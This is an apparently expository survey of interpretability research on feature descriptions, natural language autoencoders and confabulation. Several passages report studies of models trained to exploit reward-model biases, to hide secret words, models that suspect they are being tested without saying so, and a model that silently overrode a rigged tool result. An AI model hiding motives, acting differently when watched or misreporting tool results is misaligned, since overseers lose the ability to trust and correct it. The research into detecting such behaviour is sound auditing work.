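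The 82.1% probably overstates the problem. The "plural nouns" features are in 18 places across the two models, so anyone who also knew the model and the layer could rule out most of them. Some may have much the same function in different layers, in which case a shared label is correct. But according to the experts' notes, some respond to plural nouns in algebra and others in scientific writing or code, and the short label omits those differences.

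### What activates a feature and what it does

In the tests so far, the listener has had to recognize what activates a feature. But someone who wants to change a model's behaviour by amplifying or suppressing a feature needs to know how it affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, built a reference game to test whether descriptions capture this effect. They amplify a feature while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", and do the same with two other randomly chosen features. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, reads the description and the three sets of completions and has to choose the set produced by amplifying the described feature, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

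In another test, which covers inputs, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first group activates the feature more on average than the second. Across about 12,000 features from four language models, the usual descriptions, based on the texts that activate a feature most, tended to do better on this test, while descriptions based on the feature's effects tended to do better on the test with completions. The differences were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points.

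The two can disagree because a feature's causes and effects depend on different parts of the model. In an SAE, $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when a feature is active, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines what it contributes, and later layers determine how that contribution affects the output. In one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' examples, a feature is active mainly in sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these suggest that the feature represents phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A listener given only the description "business competition" could find the texts that activate the feature but might pick the wrong completions.

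Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two methods that need little compute to find out how a feature affects a model's output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into words, which shows the words that the feature makes more or less likely. The other amplifies the feature and records which words' scores change most. For 100 features, they compared descriptions based on these effects with the usual descriptions, which are based on the inputs that activate the feature. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and unrelated for 13. For another 23, the effects were a more general version of the inputs, and for the remaining 23, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. The comparison included only descriptions that passed both tests, so even the unrelated ones weren't simply failures. Descriptions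 that combined both kinds of evidence usually scored best on both tests.

Knowing a feature's effects can also help in finding inputs that activate it. Some SAE features are "dead", meaning that no text in a large collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote about 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 dead features, based on the words the feature seemed to promote or suppress. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the features in the model's main stream of activations, but for only 9% of those in its MLP layers, which add to that stream. One success in about 1,600 attempts is an easy standard to meet, though in most cases a single word was enough to activate the feature.

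The judge's success rate reached about 66% for features in the main stream and 45 to 50% for those in MLP layers. The judge therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance in the main stream, and a quarter or less in the MLP layers. The distractors were also easy to rule out, because two random features rarely have effects similar to those of the described feature. A judge who reads "dogs" would probably recognize completions about greyhounds if the other sets were about tax law and cooking, so the output test needs near misses as much as detection does.

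### Describing a feature from its direction

A feature's direction is just a list of numbers in the SAE, available without running the model on any text. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained language models to describe features from those numbers alone. They take the direction $v$, scale it to length 1 to get $\hat v$, and add it to the model's internal activations $h$ at several positions in a fixed prompt:

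$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat v$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length of the activations at those positions, and $\alpha$, normally 0.2, sets the strength of the addition. The layers after that point learn to turn the altered activations into a description of the feature, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation. Training used up to 48,000 features with descriptions from Neuronpedia, after a filtering model had checked each description against the texts that activate its feature.

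The best version agreed with Neuronpedia's description for 52.3% of 1,000 unseen features that met the training standard, and for 56.1% of 1,000 that met a stricter one. It agreed for 80.5% of 200 features that the SAE's own training had prioritized. Before training, the same model agreed at most 2.5% of the time. When Meng and colleagues added two directions at once, the model could combine their descriptions sensibly. For example, a feature for river names and one for overflowing gave "river overflow".

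These figures measure agreement between two descriptions, according to a judge model. They don't measure identification, because no listener had to use either description to pick out texts. Agreement can also understate or overstate how good a description is. One feature is consistently most active on the word "forever". Neuronpedia describes it as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer says "forever". A strict judge might count that as a disagreement, although a listener with Neuronpedia's description would be more likely than one with SAEVerbalizer's to say yes to a text about eternal life that doesn't contain the word. A model trained on Neuronpedia's descriptions could also learn to repeat their mistakes, such as calling a greyhound feature "dogs", and the judge would count each one as agreement. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't establish whether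 a description is correct.

### Replacing part of a model with its descriptions

If descriptions captured everything about when features are active, we should be able to discard the part of the model that computes the features' activations and have a listener predict them from the descriptions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), of the research group EleutherAI, tried this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They first replaced one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with a *transcoder*, which is like an SAE except that it predicts the layer's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time.

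Another model, Llama 3 8B, used a one-sentence description of each feature to estimate how active the feature was at the last token of a piece of text. Paulo and Belrose adjusted the estimates so that each feature was active about as often as it really is, kept the 32 highest, and fed them back into Pythia. They then measured Pythia's *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

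| What replaced the layer | Pythia's loss was about the same as |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 3.19 nats per token |
| Transcoder with its real activations | A copy trained on 25% of the data |
| Transcoder with activations estimated from descriptions | A copy trained on 10–15% of the data |
| Zeros | Similar to the row above |

The descriptions therefore helped very little here, because a listener that ignored them and marked every feature inactive would have done nearly as well. Replacing only the features with the best detection scores did less damage than replacing a random selection, so the scores contain some information, but the result was still hardly better than setting the same features to zero.

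Paulo and Belrose blame false positives. Before the adjustment, the listener was right about roughly 80% of inactive features. With 32,768 features, that means about 6,500 inactive ones seem active, alongside the 32 that really are. Even 99% accuracy on inactive features would leave over 300 false positives. The adjustment removes most of the false positives, but also many of the features that the listener had correctly identified.

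A companion experiment by EleutherAI on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, shows the contrast with detection more clearly. The group's descriptions had previously scored 76% on detection. In the new task, Llama 3.1 8B found 42% of the features that were active at a given token and correctly rejected about 90% of the inactive ones. Only about 50 of the SAE's 131,000 features are active at once, so at these rates the listener would label about 13,000 features active, of which only about 21 would actually be active. Even for features known to be active, its estimates of how active they were correlated at only about 0.2 with the true values.

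This is a much harder reference game than detection, because every other feature in the layer is a distractor. Few uses of a description need that much precision. Someone looking for texts about Texas, for example, can tolerate some false alarms. The listeners were also small by current standards, but a larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, found only slightly more of the active features (44% instead of 42%), which suggests that much of the problem lies in the descriptions. Even a better listener can't tell a greyhound feature from a poodle feature if both descriptions say "dogs". Paulo and Belrose suggest writing descriptions from pairs of very similar features, so that the describer has to mention how they differ.

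## Training a speaker and a listener on a model's activations

Most of the models that wrote those feature descriptions were not trained on the listener's mistakes. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trains the speaker and listener together. The speaker describes an activation, the listener rebuilds it from that description alone, and the speaker learns which words help. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the speaker the *activation verbalizer* and the listener the *activation reconstructor*. Nobody needs to know what the activation means, because the listener's reconstruction is compared with the original activation.

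### How the training works

An NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a simple learned map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

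Training aims to make the average squared error as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $z$ is a description of $h$ written by the verbalizer $AV$, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $h$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.

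At first, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it hasn't been trained to interpret an activation in place of a word. The researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would most need to consider to predict the next words. For a Korean history text that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's summary included that the next token had to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the matching activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. They gave Claude only the texts, so its summaries are educated guesses about what the activations contain.

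The two halves then train on each other. The verbalizer describes a batch of activations, and the reconstructor guesses each activation from its description. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring its guesses closer to the real activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with the reward

$$r(h,z) = -\|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that received higher rewards than the others.

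This reward doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also use a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to keep the verbalizer's wording from drifting too far. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed this method with Qwen3-8B. They measured drift from the verbalizer's starting version in each run and gave the penalty a weight of 0.01.

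The usual measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The summaries alone bring FVE to about 0.3–0.4, and joint training raises it to 0.6–0.8. Progress slows down, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

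A verbalizer can also score well by quoting the original text. The reconstructor comes from the same model as the activation, so it can easily produce a similar activation when given that text. The descriptions are too short to copy everything, but some quote whole sentences. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, without any description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that received 12 consecutive activations reached about 0.8, which is only 44% of the possible improvement over 0.64. On average, its descriptions shared a run of 11 tokens with the text. An FVE in the 0.6s is therefore weak evidence that a description contains any interpretation.

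### From reconstruction to identification

FVE isn't a hit rate, but a short calculation connects the two. Suppose a listener has several candidate activations and picks the one closest to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. If we scale the total variance to 1, an FVE of 0.7 leaves an average squared error of 0.3. For a target $h$ and a distractor $h'$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|h' - \hat{h}\| \;\ge\; \|h' - h\| - \|h - \hat{h}\|$$

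The listener chooses correctly if the left side is greater than $\|h - \hat{h}\|$. This must be true if the distractor is more than twice as far from the target as the reconstruction is. Doubling a distance quadruples its square, so the listener can't mistake a distractor for the target if the squared distance between them exceeds 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

Two activations from unrelated texts have an average squared distance of 2, because each has an average squared distance of 1 from the mean and these squared distances add when the deviations are independent.

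| FVE | Squared error | Squared distance beyond which a distractor is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (after the summaries) | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At an FVE of 0.35, a typical random distractor is still close enough to confuse the listener, but by 0.6 it is not. These are averages, so the listener can still pick a random distractor over the correct activation when that activation's error is unusually large.

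This guarantee does not hold for closer distractors. Suppose two activations have a squared distance of 0.4 and the verbalizer writes the same description for both. The reconstructor's best guess is the point halfway between them, at a squared distance of 0.1 from each. FVE for the pair is then 0.9, but a listener can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

A listener can often do better than the guarantee, because the error may come from omitted details that have nothing to do with the difference between the candidates. However, Denamganaï points out that the training never compares the target with a distractor, so the verbalizer has no particular incentive to mention the detail that separates two similar activations.

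Close distractors occur in practice. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to four language models and to copies fine-tuned to hide a secret word. They measured the squared distance between each copy's activations and the original's, relative to the variance between neutral prompts. The median was 0.09 to 0.18 on neutral prompts, depending on the model, and 0.26 to 0.72 on prompts that tried to extract the word. An NLA would need an FVE of about 0.98 to guarantee that a listener could tell activations apart at a squared distance of 0.09.

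### What a successful description can leave out

Chalnev independently developed a similar method, *cycle-consistent activation oracles*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of while preparing their paper. The name comes from machine translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should be close to the original. Chalnev's verbalizer first learned to answer questions about activations from Qwen3-8B and to predict nearby tokens, instead of learning from summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for accurate reconstructions.

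Chalnev also tested identification directly by reconstructing each of 1,000 activations from its description and checking which of the 1,000 was closest to the reconstruction. The closest was the original activation 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. This fits the calculation, since most of the other activations were presumably far away.

The descriptions did much worse in a comparison with *linear probes*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one property using a weighted sum of an activation's numbers. To test the descriptions, GPT-5 read each one and answered a yes-or-no question about the same property. The table shows accuracy for activations at the last token. Guessing would give about 50%.

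| Property | Linear probe | GPT-5 with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Sports news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Positive or negative review | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probe outperformed the descriptions in every comparison. The descriptions failed on language partly because the training text was all in English, and adding other languages raised the score to 78.5%. But arithmetic showed a similar gap. For problems with two-digit answers, a probe could always recover the answer's first digit from the activation, while the descriptions included that digit only 52% of the time and never gave the full answer.

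The comparison favors probes in one respect, because each probe was trained on the question it had to answer, while the verbalizer wrote its descriptions without being given the questions. Still, a listener can use a description to pick out one activation from 1,000 even when the description omits something the activation clearly contains.

### Evidence that the text is informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions reveal facts that the researchers already knew, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. NLAs of three Claude models generally improved on five such tests during training, though some gains were small, such as one from 83% to 86%. A language model that only read the conversation would probably do well on all five.

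Bazzani and Mossing chose facts that Qwen3-8B has trouble reporting from the text itself: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. They asked the model for each fact in 32 different ways. With almost every wording, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the facts could be inferred from it. The NLA descriptions showed that Qwen3-8B's activations contained more information about these facts than the model could report from the text.

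Bazzani and Mossing also followed the scores over 500 rounds of training. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became less likely to reveal when a book was written or to name a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that other details may crowd out such information because it contributes too little to reconstruction.

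#### Editing the description

A stronger test is to change a description and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference $\Delta$ to the real activation at the line break:

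$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding a "mouse" direction might make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and added the resulting difference to the activation at one token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction, although the edit didn't mention any particular number. This is better evidence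 that the description captured something the model used. However, the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

#### Finding a hidden motive

NLAs can also help investigators who don't know what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, which led researchers to suspect the training data. They then found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with untranslated answers.

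A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models prefer this. An automated auditor had to work out the motive behind dozens of such habits. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for auditors without one, even those with other tools for studying the model's internals.

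The NLA's training texts didn't mention the biases, but the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so information about them may have carried over. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, the idea that connects them. The auditors with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time. They didn't find significantly more of the odd habits, so the main benefit was in connecting habits to a motive.

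NLA descriptions also suggest that Claude often suspects it is being tested without saying so, including on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Many details in these descriptions are false, however, so readers have to treat each one with caution.

### Describing the difference between two models

One way to focus a description on what separates two activations is to subtract one from the other first. For the same prompt $x$ and token position $p$, Blasi Núñez and colleagues take the activation of a fine-tuned model and subtract that of the original:

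$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x;\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}) - h_p(x;\theta_{\text{original}})$$

They then have the verbalizer describe $\Delta_p(x)$, which ideally contains only what fine-tuning changed. The verbalizer had been trained only on whole activations, so it wasn't obvious that it could do this.

They first checked whether arithmetic on activations carries over into the descriptions, using analogies like "king − man + woman", where the expected answer is "queen". When they combined activations from the words themselves, 80 to 87% of the descriptions included the expected answer, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. Even for analogies where the last word ("woman") never brought up the answer by itself, the combination did so 77 to 82% of the time.

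Blasi Núñez and colleagues next tested 20 fine-tuned copies of each model, each trained to hint at one secret word without ever saying it. They found that descriptions of the difference named the secret word for most copies, using only neutral prompts that gave no clue to it. Earlier, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had applied verbalizers to 12 copies of this kind without subtracting anything, and the secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14 to 27% of token positions.

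The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, among the standard tokens that open a conversation and introduce the assistant, so an auditor could discover the word without designing a special prompt or having the fine-tuned model write anything. But the descriptions also mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for many copies with other secrets. Finding "book" in one description is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor also checks descriptions of other fine-tuned models.

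The researchers also trained the NLA further on differences, adding a bonus to its reconstruction reward whenever a description contained the right word. On seven copies held out of training, the share of descriptions naming the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. This version loses one of the original method's main advantages because the bonus requires an answer key.

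Secret words are easy to score, but auditors usually care about broader changes. In another test, an automated agent used descriptions of the difference to work out what was wrong with three models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports. On a scale from 1 to 5, its findings averaged 2.7 with the NLA, 3.2 with an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) and 3.6 with a method that combines several simpler techniques. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.8.

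Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked at why the NLA fell behind. Its descriptions tended to open with labels such as "blog-style article tone" and mention finance only in passing, and the agent took the repeated labels to be the main finding. Subtraction had removed much of what the two models shared, but the verbalizer still tended to describe genre and format, which made the useful detail easy to miss.

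### Ranking candidate concepts against each other

An NLA writes only one description of an activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) instead has possible descriptions compete for the same activation, which is closer to a true reference game. Its method, Concept Lens, looks for short phrases such as "black hole".

In one of their examples, a model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. It should answer "event horizon", and probably has to think of a black hole on the way. Existing tools such as J-lens rank the single tokens that an activation makes the model likely to produce later. In this example "black" comes eighth, but that token could equally be the start of "black coffee". Concept Lens works in two steps:

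1. It takes promising first tokens from such a ranking and has the model complete them, with the original prompt as context. This produces a list of candidate phrases.
2. It puts each phrase into a fixed prompt that asks the model to keep the concept in mind, and records the activations that follow. From these it derives a direction for the phrase, and it scores the phrase by how closely its direction matches the original activation.

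The phrases compete with each other and with every token in the model's vocabulary, so a vague phrase that fits the activation fairly well can still lose to one that fits better.

Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 incomplete sentences with five language models. Each sentence hinted at a concept the model would need, without naming it. A trial succeeded if the concept ranked in the top ten at any middle layer they examined. They used two sources of first tokens, J-lens and a variant called R-lens, and compared them with Template Lens, which chooses from a fixed list of 38,400 concepts. The table averages the results across models.

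| Method | Success with its own candidates | Success with the right concept added |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 37% | 89% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 54% | 90% |
| Template Lens | 22% | 74% |
| Random ranking | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

When the right concept was among the candidates, Concept Lens usually ranked it highly. It failed mostly because the first step hadn't proposed the concept. An NLA's score can't separate failures to propose the right concept from failures to choose it, because the verbalizer proposes and chooses its words in a single step.

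Gong and colleagues tested whether the directions affect the model's answers by removing one concept's direction from an activation and adding another's. In 16 to 59% of trials, depending on the model and the lens, the answer that fits the new concept entered the model's top ten and the original answer dropped out. Adding random directions had this effect in less than 2% of trials.

The method can also reveal differences that don't show in a model's replies. Llama-3.1-8B replied similarly to the same phrase in a sarcastic and a sincere conversation, but "humour or irony" ranked 3rd among the candidates in the sarcastic conversation and 4,930th in the sincere one.

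A low rank is harder to interpret than a high one because, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, a model may not represent the concept that a sentence seems to require. If the model has learned to answer "event horizon" directly, leaving "black hole" out of the top ten would be correct, but the test would count it as a failure.

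## Whether explanations that identify an activation are true

A description can lead a listener to the right activation and still make many false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured both properties for four publicly released NLAs. A judge that read only the descriptions picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. Yet the original texts contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. Researchers call such claims *confabulations*.

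### Identifying an activation and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld explain how this can happen. Suppose a verbalizer writes that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the two quoted words are all the reconstructor needs, deleting the claim about bad news doesn't harm the reconstruction. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class, affects the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the reconstruction.

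Šekrst and Geld call the part about "sorry" an identifying clause, because it picks out the activation, and the part about bad news a characterizing clause, because it describes what the activation does. For example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how a model gets from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only "Texas" would score them equally. They admit that this example is idealized, since a real activation contains much more than Texas.

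Denamganaï proves a more general result. Let $\sigma$ be any consistent, reversible rewriting of descriptions, such as swapping "Texas" and "Norway" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer $AV$ applies the rewriting and the reconstructor $AR$ undoes it before reading, then

$$(AR \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ AV) = AR \circ AV$$

The reconstructions and the FVE stay the same, but a person now reads that Dallas is in Norway. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. The proof doesn't show that real NLAs do anything like this, and wholesale swaps seem unlikely because training starts from ordinary English and penalizes drift from it.

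### What the interventions confirm

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up each of their case studies with a method other than reconstruction, and Šekrst and Geld credit them for this. These checks differ a lot in how much they confirm.

The most convincing case concerns a tool result that Claude Opus 4.6 ignored. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanation was that the model had already worked out 491 and was relying on that. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active before the tool ran, and it outweighed one for "ends in 92" when the model gave its answer. The graph doesn't depend on the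 NLA, so it independently supports the NLA's claim about what the model was doing.

The same descriptions mentioned deception at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone, but the graph doesn't show whether they are right.

In experiments, editing a description to change a rhyme or turn a reward into a penalty changed the model's behavior. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words pick out something that affects the output. But the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions carries the content of the edit, so the model may simply respond as it would to a prompt about penalties. The activation might contain a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or only a tendency towards certain answers,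 and the same edit could affect any of these.

The evidence is weaker for whether a model believes it is being tested, which nobody can observe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made the belief more or less likely and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. They did this in three ways:

- They compared transcripts of tests with real conversations.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual request for help with a lab result.
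- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested.

The descriptions mentioned testing more often or less often, as predicted, although several of the differences after the rewrites were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. This objection is strong against the comparisons between prompts but weaker against the third experiment, which left the prompts unchanged. However, the direction used in that experiment came from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, so it could represent the topic of testing as much as a belief that a test is happening.

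The absence of a claim is even harder to interpret. In one evaluation, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion.

### How often claims about the text are true

Claims about the text a model was reading are much easier to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into claims and compare each one with the text. Haiku found support for 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about entities and 24% of claims about details, such as alleged quotations. The false claims were usually still related to the text. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

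Next, they deleted one claim at a time. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which might suggest that reconstruction is at least a rough test of truth. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor may instead be responding to how close a claim is to the text's content, since deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, and true claims are the closest on average. If false claims lowered the verbalizer's reward, they should also have become rarer with training, but their rate stayed roughly flat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak verifier because both trends were noisy.

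Repetition is a somewhat better guide to whether a claim is true. When the NLA described each of the last ten tokens of a text separately, claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But an NLA can repeat a mistake. For example, the word "book" kept appearing in descriptions of models that had other secret words.

### Starting from false descriptions

An NLA first learns to write by imitating summaries from Claude, so its truthfulness may depend on whether those summaries are true. In an experiment that Denamganaï cites, researchers asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was false but related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on the false summaries and a control on ordinary ones, then gave both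 the usual joint training. Another Claude model judged whether each claim was plausible, meaning true of the text.

| | Started from false summaries | Started from ordinary summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before joint training | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Plausible claims before joint training | 0.08% | 21% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 0.7% | 7.6% |

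Joint training nearly closed the gap in reconstruction, but the control's claims were still about ten times as likely to be plausible. The control became less truthful as its reconstructions improved. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) than either of these, but its claims were true far more often, though this comparison involves different models and judges.

The researchers also tested what joint training removes. In one version, every summary ended with the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. This sentence disappeared within the first 100 of roughly 780 rounds. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries, for instance by comparing a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 rounds, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage. By the end, only two in 1,000 did, and those expressed no affection for it. Descriptions can't exceed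 150 tokens, so words that don't help rebuild the activation take up space that useful words could fill. A false claim that varies with the activation can survive because it can still help the reconstructor rebuild the activation.

An NLA may reconstruct activations so well from almost entirely false descriptions because a few true fragments supply most of the useful information. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it was supposed to make everything false. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which concerns that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

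Alternatively, the falsehoods may follow a pattern. If Claude invents fishing villages for one kind of text and something else for another, the reconstructor can learn which invention goes with which kind of text. The result with final paragraphs favors the first explanation, but both could be true.

### Reversing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined which claims a reconstruction depends on. The audit used the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and scored each reconstruction $\hat h$ of an activation $h$ by

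$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - f}{1 - f}$$

where $\cos$ measures how closely two activations point in the same direction, and the floor $f$ is its average when reconstructions are paired with the wrong activations. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then reversed a single claim $c$ in the description $z$ to produce $z_{\neg c}$, and Dingeto measured the drop:

$$\Delta(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

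A claim is *grounded* if the drop exceeds a threshold. This means the reconstructor uses the claim, whether or not it is true.

The original descriptions scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10). Dingeto also altered whole descriptions to find out what the high score depended on.

| Change to the description | Score |
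|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.75 |
| Mask words like "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Substitute synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor evidently relies on the general meaning of a description, which remains when one detail changes. This is partly because the activations contain few details. On a scale from chance (0%) to perfect (100%), linear probes scored only about 6% at recovering specific facts from a single activation, compared with 18% for the gist. A verbalizer that writes many specific claims will therefore have to make some up.

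The 2% is a lower bound, as Dingeto stresses. In a control that used a topic known to be present in the activation, reconstruction detected the topic only 28% of the time. The control was a different test, but if the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would still be under 8%. The audit could also miss redundant claims, because if two claims carry the same information, reversing either one alone may change very little, just as Alice would still have a tan if she had skipped only Rome or only the salon.

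The results also depend on which model makes the edits. One that Dingeto tried made a valid edit only 68% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text, which inflated the apparent share of grounded claims about sevenfold. The audit used another model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. Both raised the reward without improving the audit results. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

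### Private codes

It is hard to know exactly what a real activation contains, so Dingeto also trained small language models on stories built from a template. Each story has a name, a place and an object, followed by an activity and an ending. The activation comes from the middle of the story, before the model has read the activity or the ending, so it can't contain either.

In one story Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The table shows what two NLAs wrote about it and how much the score fell when Dingeto reversed each detail. The last column is for a model with special training, described below.

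| Detail | Truth | Ordinary model | Specially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia (0.01) | Mia (0.33) |
| Place | forest | market (0.10) | forest (0.32) |
| Object | compass | mirror (0.11) | compass (0.33) |
| Activity | juggle | paint (0.14) | juggle (0.00) |
| Ending | bead | shell (0.00) | acorn (0.00) |

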